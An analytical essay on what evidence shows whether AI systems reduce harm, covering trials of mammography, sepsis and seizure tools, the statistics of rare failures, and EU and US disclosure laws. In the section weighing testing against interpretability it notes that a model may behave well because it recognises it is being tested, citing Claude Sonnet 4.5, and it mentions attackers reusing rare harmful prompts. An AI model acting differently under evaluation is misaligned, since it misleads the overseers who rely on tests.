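A wrong answer that gets past a doctor doesn't always hurt the patient. A nurse may notice the mistake an hour later, or the patient may recover anyway. To find out whether a system makes people safer, researchers need outcome evidence, meaning measurements of harm or benefit to people when the system is in use.

### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers have to define the harm before they start and count it the same way for everyone. For example, they might count each time doctors put a breathing tube back within 48 hours of removing it. They also need a comparison group that differs only in whether it has the system, which usually means assigning patients at random, and enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance.

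Measurement of harm should continue after a trial ends, because software, patients and staff change. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of clinicians who use AI. In one trial, software that marks suspicious spots during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in another study, doctors who had routinely used AI found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before they started using it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, patients would be worse off whenever the software was unavailable, and an ordinary trial of the software would not show this.

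A trial can show that a system reduces harm without showing that interpretability is the reason. To test whether interpretability is responsible, researchers have to compare the interpretable system with an equally accurate opaque one, and give staff the same training and similar interfaces for both. If the interpretable system is less accurate, the trial still helps a hospital decide which one to buy, but it can't separate the effect of interpretability from the effect of accuracy.

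We don't know how often anyone has made this comparison. None of the nine studies behind Sánchez's main findings did, but Sánchez searched for studies of clinicians with and without AI, so the review doesn't rule out such a trial. The comparison is also missing from a large Swedish trial of mammography software, a trial of sepsis alerts in Ohio and several hospital studies of a readable seizure score.

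### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose each use of a system has the same small probability *p* of causing harm, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 cases without harm, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would mean about 300 people harmed in a million cases. The developer would need about 3 million cases without harm to bring the limit down to one in a million.

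Showing that one system causes less harm than another also takes many cases. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates of harm, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial to detect a fall in the rate of harm from 1% to 0.8% needs about 35,000 people in each group. Researchers would then expect 350 harms in one group and 280 in the other, a difference of 70. Chance alone typically shifts this difference by about 25 in either direction. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 times the typical shift, which here means more than 49. With an expected difference of 70, about 80% of such trials would detect the fall. If the harm were 100 times rarer, each group would need about 3.5 million people.

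Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, which often isn't true. Patients in the same hospital share staff, equipment and habits, so their results tend to be similar. If researchers assign whole hospitals to a system instead of individual patients, they have to multiply the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the correlation between results within a hospital. With 100 patients per hospital, a correlation of only 0.01 nearly doubles the size of the trial.

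The calculations also assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can deliberately choose cases that don't. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a million. A test with 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of including no such prompt. An attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly, so the failure rate measured on ordinary users can't be used to estimate the attacker's success rate.

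Changed conditions cause a similar problem without anyone intending it. If a hospital buys a new scanner, 10,000 clean cases from the old one may not apply, and collecting more of them wouldn't help.

### A large trial of an opaque system

The best evidence on patient outcomes for a deep-learning system in medicine may come from the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by about 44%.

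| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI therefore found more cancers with no more false alarms. The last row, the rate of interval cancers, is closest to a measure of harm, because cancers that appear between screenings usually have a worse prognosis. The rate was 12% lower with AI (about 82 cancers, compared with 93 without it), but this could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

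The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. A trial with an 80% chance of confirming a 12% fall would have needed about 590,000 women in each group.

The higher share of cancers found is also hard to interpret. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Later screenings would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, so AI helped doctors treat those earlier. But some might never have caused symptoms, and finding them would raise the share while exposing women to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

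Radiologists got little explanation from the software. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists saw an overall score for every examination. For examinations that scored 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, each with its own score, but only after reading the images without them. The marks showed where the program had found something but not why it was suspicious. A press page from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, *AI enhanced mammography screening significantly improves breast cancer detection*, quotes the trial's researchers as saying they showed this information "to introduce a beneficial bias". The researchers wanted radiologists to look harder at high-risk examinations and worry less about low-risk ones.

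The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much the marks contributed. Radiologists also knew which group they were reading for, and may have read more carefully in one of them. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that AI can help even if radiologists don't see its results while reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram in that study, and that a case with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. Neither study tested whether a fuller explanation would have helped, since no group received one.

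MASAI's results also come from one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed. The newer version may work better when used in the same way, but a hospital that installs it is relying on a trial of an older version.

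A program can also behave differently without a version change. Google tested its mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms and then ran it at 12 screening sites in Britain without letting it affect patients' care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that Google had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

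### A simple model that failed outside tests

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals about sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this first version was a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and is trained with a penalty on large weights. This is one of the simplest kinds of model in use, but Epic kept the details of its own model proprietary.

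*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis whom they had not treated with antibiotics in time.

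Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are unreliable, and had treated the time when doctors intervened as its onset. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh added that Epic's analysis used a different definition but wasn't wrong.

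Being able to read the model's weights might have helped doctors spot one of its problems. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may also have contributed to its poor performance. A doctor who saw a weight on antibiotic orders might have realised that such an order usually means somebody already suspects an infection, much as doctors questioned the asthma rule. But the weights would not have revealed that the billing codes were unreliable, because that fault lay in the training data. Hospitals couldn't easily check the weights, and Singh called for a better understanding of the inner workings of such tools in ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021). The case shows that a simple model can perform badly, but it doesn't test a model that users could read.

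In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses gradient-boosted trees and is harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version predicted sepsis better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This doesn't prove that opaque models predict sepsis better, because Epic also made other changes, such as letting each hospital train the model on its own patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged by the new version did not have sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

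Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 encounters and got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Doctors never saw the scores, which avoids a problem that Wong and colleagues describe in their own study. Their definition of sepsis requires antibiotics and a culture test, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which could make the alert more likely to be counted as correct.

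None of these figures shows whether patients did better, but the one randomised trial of Epic's alerts surprisingly found that patients did better with them. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studied 598 patients at an emergency department in Cleveland in 2019, when only the first version existed. For about half of them, the records system displayed a warning flag and notified a pharmacist. These patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the other group. Over the next 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

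A model with poor accuracy elsewhere may therefore have helped patients when a hospital combined it with a good routine. The pharmacist may have mattered more than the model, and the trial can't separate their effects. It was also a small trial at a single hospital. An Epic manager told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the trial ended early because the routine worked so well. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overestimate benefits.

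### Readable scores in use

The seizure score 2HELPS2B is a better test of readability, because doctors can memorise the whole model. Some patients with brain injuries have seizures with no outward signs, which only an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can reveal. Long recordings are expensive. Rudin, Berk Ustun and a group of doctors used data from nearly 5,500 patients to produce a score of up to seven points. Patients get one point for each of five signs, such as an earlier seizure, and two for brief rhythmic bursts that may be seizures. Those who score 0 after the first hour need no further monitoring, while those who score 1 need 12 hours in total and those who score 2 need 24.

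*Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a Duke University article by Kingery, reports that two hospitals cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6% in a year, which saved $6.1 million and let them monitor nearly three times as many patients. Brandon Westover, one of the doctors who developed the scorecard, argues that it saves lives by revealing seizures that would otherwise go unnoticed. That is plausible, but the figures measure equipment use, and the article doesn't report how many seizures were treated or deaths prevented.

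Other hospitals have compared patients before and after they introduced the score. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring time for low-risk patients fell by 22.5% at a Texas hospital system. The monthly averages it lists, about 27.1 hours before and 22.6 after, imply a fall of about 17%. Doctors often didn't follow the score even though they could understand it. Patients who scored 0 were monitored for an average of 16.4 hours instead of one hour. Some doctors may have had good reasons, since the team notes that sedation can affect the recording.

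None of the 101 low-risk patients had a recorded seizure after the change. By the rule for clean records, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. It could be even higher, because doctors can't see a silent seizure after they switch off the monitor. Valaparla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such seizures.

This problem is more worrying in *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (Whalen, Aseem and colleagues, 2022), which followed 235 patients at a neurological intensive care unit. After doctors began using the score, they monitored all groups for less time and detected far fewer seizures in high-risk patients. These patients may have had fewer seizures, or the doctors may have missed more of them. Whalen and colleagues say the sample is too small to draw conclusions.

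A better study would measure an outcome that doesn't depend on how long the monitor runs, such as disability six months later. It would also assign hospitals at random, because a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the score from other changes in the same months. This would show whether the score works, but to test whether its readability matters, the study would also need some hospitals to use an equally accurate neural network that recommends monitoring times without showing its reasons.

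Wide use of a readable rule does not show that the rule is beneficial. Hospitals commonly use a short checklist of signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, to trigger sepsis alerts. According to the registration of the trial *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care*, it is unknown whether these alerts improve care.

### Testing behaviour or understanding the model

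If an opaque system can do well in a large trial and a simple one can fail, perhaps a buyer should care only about tested behaviour. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes this argument. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first but gradually learn to rely on it. Shen thinks people should state exactly what they trust a system to do, then estimate

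P(the system does it | evidence about its behaviour)

Testers can measure harm directly when they have plenty of cases from the conditions in which people will use the system. Shen concludes that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Explanations also need checking, and a weak model that people can interpret may deserve less trust than a strong one they can't.

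*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) similarly proposes that regulators make testing before and after release the main requirement, with independent auditors and liability for harm. It would still require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant, and it warns against using good test results as an excuse for secrecy.

The sepsis model supports their case, since researchers discovered its poor performance by testing it on new patients. But tests can miss a rare failure, which may not occur in any practical number of cases, as the rule for clean records shows. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

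Even a large, well-run test may not predict what will happen when a system is used under new conditions. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, but no past records could show what would happen if hospitals used it to decide whom to admit. Doctors found the danger by reading the rule, whereas a trial could have revealed it only by sending asthmatics home.

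Shen's argument is compatible with this example. Shen grants that interpretability can provide useful evidence from less data when testers can't get cases from the real conditions of use and have to infer how the model will behave there. Interpretability can also help when people can't fully specify what they want from the system.

The reply to Shen shows that understanding is needed, but not that anyone can achieve it. The same doctors who questioned the asthma rule missed similar faults involving chest pain and lung disease. No current tool can establish that a large neural network lacks a dangerous feature. Tested behaviour is better evidence than an explanation when harms are fairly common, appear soon and affect people like those in the trial. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a developer may have neither enough tests nor enough understanding, and has to reduce the possible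 harm in another way, such as restricting what the system can access.

### What incident reports can add

Reports of accidents and near misses can reveal kinds of failure that no tester thought of. Even one well-documented case lets researchers look for the same fault in other systems or add it to their tests.

Reports can't show how often a failure happens, because they usually don't include how many times people used the system. Ten reports would suggest a rate of one in 1,000 if people used the system 10,000 times, but one in a million if they used it 10 million times. The number of harmful incidents is also uncertain, because staff may not report them all. If they report one in ten, ten reports represent 100 incidents. A hospital that encourages reporting may therefore look more dangerous than one that discourages it, even where a law requires both to report.

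Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. Staff notice a false sepsis alert because it interrupts them, but when the model misses a patient with sepsis, nothing appears on the screen. If the patient dies, the family and the doctors may blame the infection and never suspect the software. To find out how often the model misses patients, a hospital would have to review a random sample of those for whom it raised no alert.

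## What laws ask for, and whether disclosure rules change anything

AI laws seldom require a company to show that its system reduces harm. More often, they require the company to publish something, give users enough information, or explain a decision to the person affected. The table compares seven sets of rules in the EU and the US.

| Rule | Duty | Who must be able to understand what | Must anyone show an effect on harm? |
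|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Make high-risk systems transparent and supply instructions | The organisation using a system: its output | No, but the instructions must state accuracy and known risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems for human oversight | The people overseeing a system: its abilities, limits and output | No; the article sets no test of how many errors they catch |
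| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain certain decisions on request | The person affected: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| US exemption for clinical software | Show the basis of recommendations, in return for escaping device regulation | Clinicians: the basis of each recommendation | No |
| US credit rules | Give reasons for refusing credit | The applicant: the main reasons | No |
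| State laws on developers of the most capable models | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents; Illinois adds audits | The public and officials: the company's safety procedures | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Publish a yearly bias audit of hiring tools | Job applicants: how often the tool selects each group | No; the law sets no pass mark |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or screens job applications, and many medical devices. *Article 13* requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals and banks. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, the conditions that may lower it, and foreseeable risks to health. They need to describe features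 that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a company could comply by supplying an opaque neural network with good instructions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A regulator could take "effectively" to mean the company must measure how many errors overseers catch, but the article contains no such explicit requirement. Other articles require testing and risk management, so transparency alone does not satisfy the Act.

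These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. This was partly because of delays in writing the technical standards meant to give companies practical ways to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission must now request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product law together. Until those standards exist, companies have little guidance on how much transparency is "sufficient".

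The right to an explanation applies from an earlier date. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision that a deployer based on certain high-risk systems can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could explain the AI's role without understanding the model, for instance by saying that the model's score decides every application below €10,000. The right covers only systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which leaves out most medical devices. So a patient whose doctors followed bad advice from ventilator software would usually have no right to an explanation under this article.

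According to *Article 86*, a page in an unofficial guide to the AI Act, the right to an explanation took effect on 2 August 2026. However, under the Digital Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design changes significantly after the postponed date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that "operators" include deployers. Read literally, this means that a private bank that keeps using a scoring system from 2025 may never owe applicants an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems don't change.

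### Software that US clinicians can check

US law comes closest to treating transparency as a substitute for proof of safety in its rules on clinical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 says that software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them:

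1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

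For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that companies identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm and on what data, and report the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, so the model doesn't have to be directly interpretable. The FDA sets no minimum accuracy in the guidance and doesn't require a trial of whether clinicians catch wrong advice, although it says some developers may need to test usability.

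One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on the written report and the patient's records. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It remains a device because clinicians can't see exactly which information it uses, how the training and validation data differ, or which variables most influenced its suggestions. If the developer supplied these details, the program would no longer count as a device, but its suggestions would be no more accurate.

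There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Much of this software provides reference information, such as warnings that two drugs interact, and a doctor can look up the source. Reviewing every such program would delay useful tools. The FDA also doesn't apply the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because clinicians wouldn't have time to check it and automation bias increases under time pressure. Sepsis alerts and software that advises patients directly are still regulated as devices. If exempt software proves likely to cause serious harm, the health secretary can bring it back under device regulation.

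The case for disclosure is weaker for software that learns from data. A doctor can compare a recommendation with the guideline it came from, but a description of how a neural network was trained doesn't show whether its advice is right for a particular patient. The guidance encourages companies to show how the software's logic applied to a patient, but it sets no test for whether that explanation matches what the model did.

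Lawyers differ on how much the 2026 guidance changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) says they allow more products onto the market without prior review. Software that gives a single recommendation would ordinarily fail the third criterion. Under the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

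### An antibiotic tool that shows its reasons

Suppose a company sells software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA lists a tool like this among those for which it will not enforce the rules. The company's model is a neural network. The screen shows each recommendation alongside the facts the network used and the three that a post-hoc method ranks as most influential. The company also describes its training data and summarises a validation study. Doctors use the tool only for patients stable enough to give them time to think.

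If the tool meets the FDA's conditions, the company can sell it without first convincing the agency that the tool is safe and effective, or comparable to a device already on the market. A hospital could still read the validation study and ask for more evidence, but no official has to check the study or the additional evidence before the sale.

It remains unknown whether the ranked facts are the ones that determined the recommendation, whether doctors notice when the recommendation is wrong, and whether patients do better than they would without the software.

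How often doctors correct the software's errors could matter a great deal. If the software makes 200,000 recommendations a year and 4% are wrong, doctors receive 8,000 wrong ones. If they correct half, 4,000 remain uncorrected, but if they correct only a tenth, 7,200 do. The company qualifies for the same legal treatment in either case, and the experiments with clinicians give no reason to assume that doctors would correct half.

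Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel classify systems by whether they are explainable and whether anyone has validated them. They consider explainable systems without full validation useful for exploration but unsuitable for high-stakes use. The US exemption could allow such a system into a hospital, because the exemption depends on what the company discloses and not on how well the system performs.

The FDA is considering a different approach for medical devices that use generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking views on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Neither scale measures whether clinicians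 can see the reasoning, and the paper doesn't change the exemption. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either give a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the required score isn't enough.

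The regulation's official commentary describes an acceptable way to find the reasons in a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, then reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, 30 for existing debts and 10 for time at the same address, and people who just passed averaged 35, 38 and 12. The shortfalls are 15, 8 and 2, so the lender would name income and existing debts.

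In a scoring table, these reasons come from the decision rule itself. A lender that uses a neural network has to get them from a post-hoc method, and two methods may name different factors. Faithfulness matters legally because the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. But the commentary doesn't require the lender to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough even if the applicant can't tell whether it was too short.

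In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and Spiess (2022) tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on lending models. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a model's refusals, but the tools varied in quality. The study measured how well explanations matched the models, but not whether applicants understood the reasons, corrected mistakes in their records or later obtained a loan.

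### Explanations as a way to contest a decision

One argument for explanation rights doesn't depend on safety. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know the reasons for it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records confuse the applicant with a namesake who defaulted. If the bank gives the default as its reason, the applicant can have the record corrected. The explanation helps this applicant even if the bank's overall error rate stays the same.

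Knowing the AI's role also helps people find out who is responsible. If a loan officer wanted to approve the application but the bank's rules let the software overrule staff, the applicant has a complaint against whoever wrote those rules. If the officer could have overridden the score but never looked at the application, the complaint is about the officer's conduct too.

Under this argument, an explanation has to be faithful, because an applicant told that income was decisive will waste time on payslips if the network relied on the postcode. It also has to be usable. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, discusses the right in EU data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as covering both the method and the reasons for a particular result. In its 2025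 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might tell people how much a change in their personal data would have changed the result.

An explanation is of little use unless someone has the power to change the decision, so EU data protection law also gives people the right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. But explanation rights rely on individuals to find mistakes, and those with the least time or money may be the least likely to complain. To test whether these rights make treatment fairer, though not whether they make systems safer, researchers could compare how many people get a wrong decision reversed when they receive reasons and when they receive only a refusal.

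### Laws on frontier developers

Several US states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

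California's SB 53 does not require developers to make models interpretable, and neither account lists such a requirement in New York or Illinois. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that relies entirely on behavioural tests, or one that relies on interpretability tools, whether or not those tools could detect the hazard.

The three kinds of duty produce different evidence. A framework shows what a company has promised to do. An incident report shows that a particular failure happened. An auditor can check whether the company kept its promises, but this may help little if the promises were weak. Outside reviewers can go further by assessing the company's argument, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's risk report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

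These laws are too new to have a record of preventing harm. Counting the frameworks that companies publish would measure only compliance. Researchers could detect a change in behaviour by checking whether developers delayed a release, added a safeguard or fixed a fault because of a published commitment or an audit.

### What happened under New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, gives researchers a longer record to study. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year, publish the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races:

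impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't stop them from using a tool that falls below 0.8.

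Consumer Reports' *New Research* says that researchers found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates among 267 employers. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law's definition didn't cover theirs. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from a violation, because in each one the employer's website shows nothing.

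The published audits were also mostly favourable, although other research cited in the paper suggests many hiring tools fall below the federal threshold. The researchers inferred that employers were more likely to publish good results. Publishing a bad result gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit, so an employer's lawyers may advise that breaking the disclosure law is less risky. A disclosure law can therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

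The state comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's team found 17 at the same companies. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

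The employer study measured what employers published, and the comptroller measured how well the city detected violations. Neither measured whether employers changed their tools or whether fewer candidates faced discrimination. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

To estimate the law's effect on discrimination, researchers could compare employers in New York City with similar ones in New Jersey:

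effect = (change in New York City) − (change in New Jersey)

If the average impact ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.84 in the city and from 0.78 to 0.82 in New Jersey, the estimated effect would be 0.02. The estimate would be sound only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers would also need hiring data from employers that published no audit, because using only published audits would bring back the bias towards good results.

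The law's poor record shows that a duty to disclose may fail when companies can decide for themselves whether it applies and officials rarely check. It provides little evidence about interpretability, because an auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing how the tool works, and a candidate who reads the ratio learns nothing about why the tool rejected them.

### Advertising and certificates

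Regulators can challenge a "safe by design" claim under existing advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Calling the phrase a slogan may not exempt a company, because regulators consider how customers are likely to understand an advertisement. ISO/IEC warns that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. If customers read "safe by design" that way, a company needs more evidence for it than for a narrower claim.

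Claims with numbers are easier to check. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this but agreed to explain to customers how it defines and calculates such figures. By the statistical rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error to support that rate with 95% confidence.

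SB 53 similarly prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that said interpretability had eliminated such a risk might have to show why that belief was reasonable.

In the EU, advertising can also affect how officials assess a product. As Osborne Clarke shows, the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the company's "promotional or sales materials and statements". It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. If a company advertises that explanations help doctors catch bad advice, an assessor could treat this as part of the intended purpose and ask how many errors doctors catch.

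A certificate supports only the claim that the certifier examined. The CE marking on a high-risk system will indicate that its provider declares it to meet the requirements of the AI Act and other applicable EU product laws. Those laws don't require the system to be free of hazards. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures, not the safety of a particular product. If the ventilator company asked for a certificate saying its software was "safe by design", a careful certifier would refuse the phrase, but could certify the company's testable claim about putting breathing tubes back if a named trial had supported it.
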